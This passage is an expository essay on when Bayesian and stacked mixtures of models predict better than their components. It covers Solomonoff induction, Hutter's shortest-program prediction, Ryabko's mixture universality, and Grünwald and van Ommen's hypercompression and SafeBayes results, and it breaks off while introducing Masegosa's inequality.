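More evenly spread weights do not ensure better predictions. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs to predict counties' annual losses from each of three hazards (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires), and kept the programs that ran. Bayesian weighting put at least 0.998 of the weight on one program for each hazard. Stacking, with a penalty that kept it near the Bayesian weights, divided nearly all of the weight between two programs. On ten held-out counties per hazard, stacking scored slightly worse than Bayesian weighting for hurricanes, slightly better for wildfires and the same for floods. With only 20 training counties per hazard, this is a weak test of prediction. But for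 hurricanes, the two methods scored nearly the same even though the program with all of the Bayesian weight was not among the three with the most weight under stacking.

### What naming one expert explains

We can explain why the equal vote of A, B and C was right in a particular round by naming an expert who gave the same answer. There are always two such experts, but the pair changes from one round to the next. A reader who knows only that A agreed this time, and so expects the vote to follow A, will be wrong about the vote in a third of the rounds. No expert gives the correct answer in every round, just as no hypothesis predicted 111.

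A full list does better for a single round, because a reader can compute 0.633 and the top pick from the three probabilities and the equal weights. But the vote is so accurate because no two experts are ever wrong together, and descriptions of the individual experts leave that out. When three equally weighted experts each err in a third of the rounds, the majority's error rate depends on how their errors overlap. If no two err in the same round, the majority never errs. If their errors always coincide, the majority also errs in a third of the rounds. If A and B err in the first round, B and C in the second, A and C in the third, and no one in the next three, the majority errs in half of the six rounds.

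With Bayesian weights, naming one expert explains the mixture's prediction much better. In the third round, the one in which the mixture is wrong, C has 0.818 of the weight, and C's prediction and its two earlier successes fairly explain the mixture's top pick.

The most useful explanation of the rotating example is that the experts take turns being wrong, but this hypothesis isn't in the set. Anyone who notices the pattern can ignore the expert whose turn it is to be wrong and give the truth a probability of 0.9 in every round, for a log loss of 0.105 against the vote's 0.457. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of stacking that can use such patterns because its weights depend on the input. The paper reports that stacking helps most when different models are good for different inputs. If the weights in the rotating example could depend on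 the position in the cycle, they would go to the two experts who are right, and a reader could explain each prediction by naming either one.

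## Solomonoff induction as a mixture over all programs

The stock-return pool beat all its members, so some model outside it had to predict at least as well. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mixture that includes every hypothesis a computer could calculate. Nobody can run it exactly, but its definition is precise enough for mathematicians to prove how well it predicts and how much worse the component with the most weight predicts alone. Whether any component makes the same predictions as the mixture depends on how one divides the mixture into components.

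### Random bits in a universal machine

Let the observations be a string x of 0s and 1s. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer if its input begins with the right code. The kind used here, a monotone machine, reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time, and can never erase a bit it has written. If the input comes from flips of a fair coin, the universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

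A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out a program if a shorter prefix of it already produces x, because including both would count the same coin flips twice. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum, and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Of all the coin flips that produce x, this is the share that go on to produce a 1. In reality infinitely many programs produce any given x, but suppose there were only five:

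| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Weight given x | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0 |

The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.7. No program assigns that probability, because each one outputs a single bit. (If a program outputs x and then waits for more input, each way of continuing the input counts as a separate program.) Three of the programs output 1, the bit the mixture makes more probable.

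*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) states the main guarantee for these predictions, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. If a random source generates the data and a 500-bit code is enough to make the universal machine imitate that source, then M's expected total log loss exceeds the source's by at most 500 × ln 2, or about 347 nats, however long the data run. The average excess per bit therefore approaches zero, and with probability 1 M's predictions converge to the source's true probabilities.

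### A sum over probabilistic hypotheses

One can add up the same coin flips in another order. Every program for the universal machine consists of a code for some machine Tᵢ, followed by input for that machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the programs by the code they begin with, which gives

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Here wᵢ is the probability that the flips begin with the code for Tᵢ, and νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, given the flips that follow as input, outputs a string beginning with x.

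These components are probabilistic. For each output bit, one of the machines reads coin flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 until it is clear whether the number is below 0.7, then outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. It uses two flips per output bit on average, and its forecast is a 0.7 probability of 1 at every step. In the sum over programs, the same machine appears as many separate programs, some of which output 1 next and some 0.

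The νᵢ are the "lower semicomputable semimeasures". An ordinary probability distribution divides all of the probability of x between x0 and x1. In a semimeasure, ν(x0) + ν(x1) can be less than ν(x). The difference is the chance that the machine outputs x and then nothing more, for instance because it has entered an endless loop. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce estimates of ν(x) that only rise and that approach the true value, but without a known bound on the remaining error. The program runs the machine on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and adds 2^(−ℓ) each time an input of ℓ bits produces x. The error stays unknown because some inputs are always still running, and there is no general way to determine which of them will eventually produce x.

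Apart from a technicality about the empty string, monotone machines fed with coin flips produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so the sum runs over the whole class. Wood and colleagues also proved the converse, that any weighted sum over the whole class is the coin-flip prior of some universal machine if the weights are positive, total at most one and are lower semicomputable. Mathematicians had previously known only that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

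### The component that endorses everything

A program that can estimate every term of the sum from below can also estimate the sum from below. M is therefore a lower semicomputable semimeasure itself and belongs to the class over which it is a mixture. One of its components, νⱼ, gives every string the same probability as M does, so it makes all the same predictions, even by the strictest standard, which compares whole distributions over sequences. With a small set of hypotheses, someone would have to add the mixture to the set to get this result.

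Naming νⱼ does not explain M's predictions, because working out what νⱼ predicts requires working out what M predicts. Since νⱼ = M, the mixture equals wⱼM plus all the other terms, so the other terms add up to (1 − wⱼ)M. Deleting νⱼ and rescaling the rest therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. The weight of νⱼ also stays at wⱼ whatever the data, because νⱼ gives the data the same probability as the mixture does.

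The class also contains every other universal mixture, built with different weights or a different universal machine. As Sterkenburg points out, any two universal mixtures include each other as components with positive weight.

Whether any component forecasts 0.7 therefore depends on what counts as a component. If the components are single programs, none does, but if they are machines, the one that imitates a coin with a bias of 0.7 does, and so does the copy of M. M's predictions are the same in both cases, so the claim that no component makes a given prediction is incomplete unless it specifies the components.

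An explanation by components also includes their weights, which depend on the description too. In the coin-flip version, shorter programs have more weight, and many writers have taken this as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that fair coin flips are not essential. Feeding the universal machines bits from a biased coin, or from any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, gives exactly the same class of priors. A program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. Sterkenburg instead attributes the good predictions to dominance (M(x) is never below wᵢνᵢ(x)), which holds however one writes M down.

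Solomonoff does not seem to have minded the lack of explanations. He wrote that he liked a function devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap because it led from data to probabilities "without explicitly considering various theories or 'explanations' of the data".

### Why a mixture of computable hypotheses is not computable

A more natural class would be the computable probability distributions. A program can calculate the probability that such a distribution gives any string, to any accuracy, and the probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions add up to the probability of the string itself. There are countably many of these distributions, so one can give each a positive weight and mix them. If the data come from any computable distribution, the mixture's predictions converge to that distribution's predictions with probability 1. But unlike M, this mixture can't be one of its own components.

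The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's program of inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's general version, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some computable predictor converges to the correct bits on every computable sequence.
2. Calculate its probabilities for the first bit, and choose a bit to which it gives at most one half.
3. Do the same for the second bit, given the first, and so on without end.
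4. The resulting sequence is computable, because the predictor is. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit more than one half, so it does not converge on this sequence, which contradicts the supposition.

(If a program can only approximate the probabilities, a threshold slightly above one half works just as well.)

Suppose each outcome in a sequence is the one that Laplace's rule of succession considers less likely, or tails when the two are tied. The rule starts by giving heads and tails 1/2 each, so the first outcome is tails. It then gives heads 1/3, so the second is heads. The probabilities are now equal again, so the third is tails, after which heads gets 2/5 and comes next. The sequence continues to alternate forever. It is easy to predict, yet Laplace's rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2. Adding the alternating sequence to the set of hypotheses gives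 a better predictor, but the same method then produces another sequence that defeats the new predictor.

The predictor's log loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on every bit of its own bad sequence. A program that outputs the sequence has zero loss, so the predictor's regret relative to that program grows without limit. The mixture over all computable distributions includes that program, so its regret is at most ln(1/w), where w is the program's weight. The mixture therefore can't be computable. Computable distributions can come as close as one likes to any single probability the mixture gives, but none matches its whole distribution.

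This argument does not apply to M because no program can carry out step 2 on it. But M's predictions are even harder to calculate than its probabilities. A prediction is M(x1) divided by M(x), and since the estimates of both numbers keep rising, their quotient can move either way. Sterkenburg shows with a second diagonal argument that no program can approach the predictions from below. If one could, it could write 1s until its lower estimate for a further 1 passed one half. This would have to happen eventually, because M converges on the computable sequence of all 1s. The program could then write a 0 and start again. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which M had given less than one half, so M would fail to converge on it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a program can at most produce estimates that converge in the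 limit, with no sign of when they are close. Nobody can therefore compute the predictions of the component that agrees with M on everything.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a class of proper probability distributions that contains its own universal predictor. The class consists of machines with access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely such machines are to output 1 and may answer borderline questions at random. For example, a machine might query the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, which makes the question borderline. Because random answers avoid this contradiction, the class can contain a predictor that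 gives every string at least as much probability as the weighted sum over the class.

### The shortest program alone

The program for x with the most weight is the shortest one. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studies prediction using only that program's term of the sum. Let m(x) be 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The predictions for the next bit are m(x0)/m(x) and m(x1)/m(x), which amounts to comparing the shortest program for x followed by 0 with the shortest for x followed by 1. If the data are typical of a computable source, m(x) always stays within a constant factor of M(x). This does not guarantee good predictions, because a prediction is a ratio of two values of m, and a constant-factor error in either value can change the ratio substantially. Other researchers had nevertheless concluded from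 such results that m must predict well.

If the data follow a deterministic rule and the shortest program for the whole sequence has s bits, m gives the actual next bit a value of 1 on all but at most s occasions. Each exception means that the shortest program for the bits seen so far has become at least one bit longer, and it can never become longer than s. M has no such guarantee. However, m's values for 0 and 1 need not add up to 1, so m can give the wrong bit a value of 1 as well.

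Hutter constructs a universal machine on which this happens for a very long time. In a miniature version, the machine first reads three bits. The code 000 makes it output 0s forever. Each of the six codes from 001 to 110 makes it output a different number of 0s, from none to five, followed by a 1. The code 111 turns it into an ordinary universal machine. If the data start with two 0s, five of the three-bit codes still fit. Only one of these outputs 1 next, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of about 1/5. But the shortest program that outputs 001 is three bits long, the same as the shortest that outputs 000, so m gives 0 and 1 equal weight as the next bit.

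These ties last for six bits with three-bit codes. With 64-bit codes, they last for 2^64 − 2 bits, about 18 quintillion, and a predictor that breaks ties the wrong way gets every one of those bits wrong. Over the same stretch, the mixture's probabilities for a 1 add up to only about 44. This machine is not exotic by the usual standards, since any program for an ordinary universal machine needs only 64 extra bits to run on it. On every computable sequence, m's value for the wrong bit still eventually goes to zero.

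For random sources, m may never converge to the true probability. Its values are always 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so if the true probability of a 1 is 3/8, m is always off by at least 1/8. Rescaling m's values for 0 and 1 to add up to one still leaves gaps. The possible results are then 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/5, 4/5 and so on, so if the true probability is 5/12, midway between 1/3 and 1/2, the rescaled value is always off by at least 1/12. M converges to the true probability in both cases.

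The error can also affect decisions. In one of Hutter's examples, each bit is 1 with probability 2/5, and there are three possible actions. The first incurs a loss of 1 if the bit is 1, the second a loss of 2/3 if the bit is 0, and the third, the safe action, a loss of 3/8 either way. The first two each lose 0.4 on average, so the safe action is best, at 0.375. But the rescaled m never gives a probability strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. If it gives 1/3 or less, the first action's expected loss appears to be at most 1/3. If it gives 1/2 or more, the second action's expected loss appears to be at most 1/3. Someone who relies on m therefore never takes the safe action, and loses about 7% more than necessary on average, however much data they see.

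Hutter also considers predicting with only the heaviest hypothesis, by finding the shortest program that outputs the data so far and continuing to run it. If the data follow a computable rule, this method makes only finitely many mistakes, because each mistake eliminates a program and only finitely many programs are as short as the right one. If the data are random, the method still predicts a definite 0 or 1 each time. For a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the shortest program is typically little more than a compressed copy of the results, about 881 bits long plus the instructions for unpacking it. Such a program records how the past tosses fell but doesn't explain why the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7.

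Picking the heaviest of the probabilistic components νᵢ gives a better result than picking the heaviest program. Hutter reports that he and Jan Poland proved that this method's predictions converge for random sources, though slowly. So how much one loses by using only the heaviest component also depends on how the mixture is decomposed.

### A pattern in only some of the bits

All these guarantees assume that a computable source generates the data. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider data that are only partly regular. In their main example, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd bits can be anything. If the odd bits follow no computable rule, every program that has fitted the data so far will eventually fail. People would still notice the pattern quickly and predict every even bit. Classification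 problems often have this form. A rule may determine which letter a handwritten character represents, even if no computable rule determines which characters people will write.

One of the components νᵢ treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and makes each even bit a copy of the odd bit before it. By dominance, M's total log loss exceeds this component's by at most a constant. M could still do worse than the component on the even bits if it did better than a coin on the odd ones, so this limit on the total doesn't show that M learns to predict the even bits. Whether it does remained open for six years.

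The answer depends on what one does with the lost probability. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), since some programs output x and then nothing more. Solomonoff's normalized version divides by the sum of the two instead:

M_norm(1 given x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Lattimore and colleagues prove that M_norm learns every pattern of this kind. Each pattern is given by a computable rule that, for each possible past, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule predicts infinitely often on the actual sequence and is always right, the probability M_norm assigns to the rule's predictions converges to 1, whatever the other bits are. For the unnormalized M, the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1 on some sequences with the even-bit pattern.

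The proof cuts off the output of each program that breaks the rule at the first bit that contradicts it. The program then specifies a finite string, including where it ends, which a program that keeps obeying the rule need not do. For every infinite sequence, as the opening gets longer, the weight of programs that specify exactly that opening becomes negligible compared with the weight of programs whose output merely begins with it. So the wrong bit's share of the weight goes to zero.

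Normalization divides the probabilities of both bits by the same number, so it never changes which is larger. M therefore also eventually gives the correct even bit the higher probability every time, but the probability it gives to the data stopping does not vanish. M_norm learns to predict the even bits, but no component of the mixture has the same distribution, because every component is lower semicomputable and M_norm is not. If it were, we could compute rising estimates of the probability of every string. Since M_norm's probabilities for all strings of a given length sum to one, subtracting the estimates for all the other strings from one would give falling estimates for any given string. M_norm would then be fully computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

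With reflective oracles, Kusum can use a more direct argument. The class includes a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the universal predictor's probabilities on the odd bits. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds this hypothesis's by at most a constant. Their losses on the odd bits are identical, so the constant limits the predictor's total loss on the even bits. The argument doesn't apply to M, because a hypothesis that copies M's predictions need not be lower semicomputable. Kusum's result also covers rules that only set upper and lower limits on a probability. If the source's probabilities stay within these limits, the predictions approach the permitted range.

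"Each even bit repeats the one before" is a good explanation of the mixture's forecasts for even bits. A reader can use it to work out what the mixture will predict and to see that an exception would lower the mixture's confidence. Many components share this rule, but it is not itself a component because it gives no probabilities for the odd bits.

### The best predictor for any set of processes

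Solomonoff's class is special because it contains everything computable, but *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proves a result for any set of random processes, including uncountable sets with no structure. Ryabko measures a predictor by its average excess log loss per observation, compared with the process that generates the data, as the number of observations grows without limit. Some weighted mixture of countably many members of the set always makes the largest such excess, over all processes in the set, as small as any predictor can. For any predictor, there is also such a mixture that does at least as well on every process in the set. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) had proved the special case in which some predictor's error goes to zero on every member.

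The predictions of such a mixture can be far from those of its components, as one of Ryabko's examples shows. The set contains every infinite sequence in which the long-run share of 1s is one third, each as a separate deterministic hypothesis. The obvious predictor gives 1 a probability of 1/3 at every step. Its average loss is 0.918 bits per observation (0.637 in the natural-log units used so far), and no predictor has a better worst case. A mixture of deterministic sequences does equally well, although each sequence only gives probabilities of 0 and 1.

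The construction uses opening strings of lengths 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on in which about a third of the bits are 1s. For each string, it picks one sequence from the set that begins with that string, and for each length n, it divides a fixed amount of weight equally among the sequences picked. There are about 2^(0.918n) such strings, so each gets a share of about 2^(−0.918n), which is also roughly the probability that a coin with a bias of 1/3 would produce it. Because the mixture has only countably many components and the set is uncountable, every component eventually makes a wrong prediction on most sequences in the set. The mixture still achieves the best possible worst case. A list of its components would be useless as an explanation. A very good explanation would be that the mixture treats each bit as a toss of a coin that lands 1 a third of the time, even though that coin is not in the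 set.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or a limit on how much data the mixture will need. It also requires the true process to be in the set. Mixtures can fail when the set is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the process that generates the data. Ryabko cites his own result that there is an uncountable set of hypotheses for which some predictor matches the best hypothesis in the long run, with an average regret of zero, whatever generates the data. Every Bayesian mixture of the set's members, however, has an average regret above some fixed positive amount on at least one source.

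Ryabko therefore recommends enlarging the set until it is certain to contain the true process, even if no predictor can then have a worst-case error of zero. One can allow anything one can't model to be an arbitrary sequence, and fair coin flips are a good way to spread weight over arbitrary sequences.

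## A regression experiment in which the mixture beat the best model and still predicted badly

Few statisticians enlarge their set of models as far as Ryabko recommends. Many use linear regression knowing that some of its assumptions are false, and they expect Bayes' rule to find at least the best model in the set. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed simple data for which this expectation fails. For about the first 100 observations, the Bayesian mixture had a lower total log loss than the best model but about three times its squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) explained the cause more clearly in a shorter version with the same title.

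### Easy points and hard points

A linear model predicts a number Y from inputs X₁, X₂ and so on:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

The noise is normal, with a variance σ² that does not depend on the inputs. Each choice of coefficients and σ² is one component of the mixture. The main experiment allows up to 50 inputs. The prior favors models with fewer inputs, giving about 56% of the weight to models with none, 3% to models with four and less than 0.1% to models with 50. A uniform prior over the number of inputs gave indistinguishable results.

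The type of each observation depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, it is an "easy" point, where Y and all the inputs are exactly zero. On tails, it is a hard point, where the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and Y is 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with a variance of 1/20.

The set of models is misspecified only because the noise is not constant. The best model, meaning the one with the lowest expected log loss on new data, has the correct coefficients (0.1 for the first four inputs and zero for the rest) and a σ² of 1/40, the average of the two noise levels. It also has the lowest expected squared error, 1/40. This equals its σ², so its σ² accurately measures how far off its predictions are on average, in squared terms.

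Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate the problem with a simpler version. The inputs are the powers of a single number between −1 and 1, and Y is pure noise around zero at the hard points, so the best model's coefficients are all zero. One would expect the easy points to help in both versions, because they lie exactly on the correct line.

### Results

In the polynomial version, the weight moved to models with more and more terms as observations arrived. After 50 observations, the model with the most weight had about 50 terms. The mixture's average prediction should have been a flat line at zero, but it was correct only near the easy points and far off almost everywhere else.

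In the main experiment, the mixture's squared error averaged roughly 0.075 over the first 100 observations, compared with roughly 0.025 for the best model. Always predicting zero would have given an expected squared error of only 0.045. The mixture was also overconfident, because its actual squared error was larger than its own probabilities implied.

The mixture eventually recovers, but it needs far more data to do so with up to 100 inputs instead of 50. This suggests that it would never recover with no limit on the number of inputs. The experiments do not prove this, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

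When the noise was constant and there were no easy points, standard Bayes predicted very well with either 50 or 100 inputs. In the polynomial version, it also did well when trained on the hard points alone, so discarding the easy half of the data, which lay exactly on the correct line, fixed the predictions. The problem was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise.

### How wrong predictions can have a low log loss

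For a single linear model, the expected log loss depends on the expected squared error:

log loss = (squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For any given σ², a model with a lower log loss also has a lower squared error. Even if σ² is chosen to minimize the log loss, doubling the squared error raises the log loss by at least 0.35. So it seems impossible to have a lower log loss than the best model and three times its squared error.

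But the formula assumes the same variance everywhere, and the variance of a mixture can vary from point to point even when each component's is constant. At any point, it is the average σ² of the components plus the variance of their mean predictions. At an easy point every input is zero, so each component predicts its β₀, which the many easy points have fixed close to zero. The components nearly agree there, and the mixture's variance is close to their average σ². At a new hard point their predictions differ, so the mixture's variance is larger.

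This favors models with a small σ², which give the easy points a very high density. To keep a large weight, such a model must also pass close to all the hard points seen so far. It can do that only by using many coefficients to fit the noise, so it predicts new hard points badly. But many of these models make different predictions from one another, and their average is wide enough to avoid the very large log losses that each would incur alone.

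The table below uses the experiment's true noise levels but an invented mixture. Each component of the mixture has a σ² of 0.0025, a tenth of the best model's. At hard points, the components' predictions have a variance of 0.0225 around the mixture's mean, and that mean has an average squared error of 0.05. Log loss is negative wherever the density is above 1.

| | Best model | Mixture | Average component |
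|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at easy points | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Variance at hard points | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Log loss at easy points | −0.93 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Log loss at hard points | 0.07 | 1.07 | 22.42 |
| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.50 | 10.17 |
| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

The mixture gains 1.15 at each easy point and loses 1.00 at each hard one, so its log loss is lower than the best model's, although its squared error is twice as large. Grünwald and van Ommen found the same pattern in the polynomial version after 50 observations. The mixture's variance was far below the best model's at zero and, on average, only slightly below it elsewhere.

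A mixture can have a lower log loss than the best model without predicting badly. For example, a mixture could give half its weight to a model with the correct coefficients and a σ² of 0.0025, and half to a model with the same coefficients and a σ² of 0.05. Its average log loss would be below −0.48, and its squared error would be 0.025, as low as the best model's. Bayes' rule doesn't produce this mixture because it weights each model by how well that model alone fits all the data. The first model has an average log loss of 7.9 at the hard points and soon loses its weight. An overfitted model with the same σ² keeps its weight because it closely fits the hard points already seen.

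### A set of models that is not closed under mixing

Grünwald and van Ommen explain the result with a drawing in which the set of models has a hollow side and the true distribution lies outside the set. The best model is the one closest to the true distribution. A mixture of two models lies on the straight line between them. If that line crosses the hollow, the mixture can be closer to the true distribution than any single model is, even when both models in the mixture are much farther from it than the best model.

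Such a line can leave the set only if some averages of the set's members are not members themselves. This happens with linear models because a mixture averages their probability densities, and the average of two normal curves with different centers can have two peaks, which no single normal curve has. Averaging the models' coefficients instead would give another linear model. To contain all the averaged densities, the set would have to include every mixture of any number of normal curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

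They call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than the best single model, and "benign" otherwise. If the set of models already contains all its mixtures, misspecification can only be benign.

The drawing also resolves an apparent conflict with a theorem of the statistician Andrew Barron, which holds even if every model is wrong. In the main experiment, the theorem implies that the mixture's expected total log loss after n observations exceeds the best model's by at most about 3 ln n plus a constant. For 100 observations, 3 ln n is about 14. The mixture can stay within this bound without its weight soon gathering around the best model, because it can combine bad models into a prediction with lower log loss than the best model's.

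### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. The name comes from data compression, where a predictor's total log loss is the length of the code it gives the data. In the run they plot, the mixture's total log loss stayed below the best model's until about observation 100. By about observation 90 the gap was more than 30, a saving of at least 43 bits.

In hindsight, at least one component did as well as the mixture or better, as happens on any sequence. The best model is the one that predicts new data best, and overfitted models can beat it on data already seen. A model with 50 coefficients can pass exactly through all the easy points and up to 50 hard ones, and its log loss on those points then falls without limit as σ² shrinks. About 50 of 100 observations are hard, which probably explains why the effect ended when it did.

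If the best model were true, such a large lead would be almost impossible. Let P_mix(x) and P_θ(x) be the probabilities that the mixture and a model θ give to the whole data set x. If θ generates the data, the expected value of the ratio P_mix(x)/P_θ(x) is

sum over x of P_θ(x) × P_mix(x)/P_θ(x) ≤ sum over x of P_mix(x) = 1

A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 can reach e^K with a probability of at most e^(−K). A ratio of e^K means that the mixture's total log loss is lower than the model's by K. This gives the no-hypercompression inequality:

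P(the mixture beats the true model by K or more) ≤ e^(−K)

For K = 30 the limit is about one in ten trillion. The inequality holds whichever model in the set is true, so anyone who believes that one of them is true must give this event a probability below e^(−30), yet it had happened by about observation 90.

This is a problem for the minimum description length principle, which chooses among sets of models by how well each set compresses the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) acknowledges that when all the models are wrong, the principle can keep selecting an inferior set no matter how much data there is. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the principle's codes, which are nearly as short as the Bayesian mixture's, can compress the data better than any model in the set. The length of these codes therefore doesn't show how well any single model describes the data.

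### The mixability gap

To measure how much a mixture's log loss depends on combining its components, Grünwald and van Ommen use the mixability gap:

gap = (weighted average of the components' log losses) − (log loss of the mixture)

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if all the components with positive weight give the outcome the same probability. With fixed equal weights, the three rotating experts have a gap of 0.838 − 0.457 = 0.381 in every round. In the table of easy and hard points, the average gap is 10.67, all of it from the hard points, yet the mixture beats the best model by only 0.08. A large gap means that the components predict far worse separately than together, but the mixture may still be only slightly better than the best component.

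A Bayesian who trusts the models should expect the gap to vanish quickly. Grünwald and van Ommen prove this for countable sets of models in which no two models' probabilities for an outcome differ by more than a fixed factor, and for priors that satisfy a mild condition. With high probability under the Bayesian's own assumptions, the expected gap at observation n is at most a constant times (ln n)/n. A gap that stays large is therefore a sign of misspecification. The linear models don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

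One of their examples shows why the gap has to be added up over time. A coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Each extra head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each extra tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are about a million to one. A fair coin produces an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, in more than a third of all runs of 100 tosses. When the imbalance is this large, the gap is close to zero, and the mixture looks like a successful search for the true hypothesis. But whenever heads and tails are level, the weights are equal again, so the mixture gives heads the correct probability of 0.5 and the gap is 0.22. Over n tosses, the gaps at these level points add up to a total of the order of √n, far more than the Bayesian expects.

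### Predicting from one randomly drawn model

The advantage over the best model disappears if one predicts from a single component drawn at random according to the weights, as the Gibbs algorithm does. The expected log loss is then the weighted average of the components' expected log losses. None of these is lower than the best model's, so the average can't be lower either. In the table, drawing a single component raises the average log loss from −0.50 to 10.17. In the experiment, this method also did terribly until about observation 100, then became almost as good as the mixture.

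If randomized prediction has a low log loss, most of the weight must lie on models with a low log loss. For single linear models, a low log loss also means a low squared error. We can therefore use the log loss of randomized prediction to detect the problem that we would miss by looking only at the mixture's own log loss.

Grünwald and van Ommen use it to choose a learning rate η, which controls how strongly the data change the weights:

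weight ∝ prior × (likelihood)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights stay at their prior values. Their method, SafeBayes, tries 25 values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the randomized log loss of predicting each observation from the ones before it. It then picks the value with the lowest total. In most runs of the main experiment, the chosen value was close to 0.4.

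With this learning rate, the squared error was far lower than under standard Bayes. To reach a given squared error, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as on data with constant noise. One can't expect much better, since half the observations are identical and carry little information. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by the mixture's own log loss fails because that criterion rewards hypercompression and so favors values near 1.

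A smaller η helps because it reduces the benefit of mixing. Adding a little of a model θ to the best model lowers the expected log loss exactly when the ratio of θ's density to the best model's averages more than 1 under the true process. A learning rate of η raises that ratio to the power η. If η is small enough that the average of this new ratio is at most 1 for every model, the weights behave as if the best model were true, and standard theorems then imply that they concentrate around it. However, learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η.

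SafeBayes fixes the squared error but loses the mixture's advantage in log loss. As Grünwald and van Ommen concede, "If one is interested in log-loss, standard Bayes is just fine". They also admit that they chose their data to cause trouble and that anyone who looked at a plot would probably have used a different model. However, they cite several real data sets on which SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard Bayes. According to the supplementary material to their 2017 article, SafeBayes cannot solve some problems caused by misspecification either.

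### Methods that seek the advantage on purpose

Other researchers want the mixture to beat its best component, and look for weights that achieve this. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, start from the quantity that Bayes' rule minimizes and replace the components' average log loss in it as follows:

1. Draw m components at random according to the weights.
2. Average the probabilities that these components give to an observation.
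3. Take minus the logarithm of that average.

The new objective averages the expected result over the observations and adds a penalty for weights that move away from the prior, as in Bayes' rule. With m = 1 it is the Bayesian objective, and as m grows it approaches the log loss of the mixture. Morningstar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the objective is an upper bound on the mixture's expected log loss on new data, up to terms that don't depend on the weights. The change can take a single line of code in existing programs.

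In their example, the true distribution is a mixture of two normal curves whose centers are 8 apart. Each has a standard deviation of 2, and they hold 30% and 70% of the probability. The components that the methods use are also normal curves, but each has a standard deviation of 1, and only its center can vary. All the methods were given the same five observations, except the two methods marked in the table.

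| Method | Excess log loss over the truth, in bits |
|---|---|
| Best fit to the five observations | 12 |
| Bayes | 9.6 |
| Bayes with unlimited data | 10.0 |
| Lowest log loss of the mixture on the five observations | 0.5 |
| PAC^m | 0.38 |
| Best possible mixture | 0.0 |

With unlimited data, Bayesian updating puts all the weight on a component centered at the overall mean, between the bumps, and predicts slightly worse than it did after five observations. The best possible mixture matches the true distribution exactly. If the centers of the components around each bump have a variance of 3, adding the components' own variance of 1 gives the true variance of 4.

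Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, obtains a similar effect by rewarding disagreement. For any single observation, his inequality is

log loss of mixture ≤ average log loss of components − V

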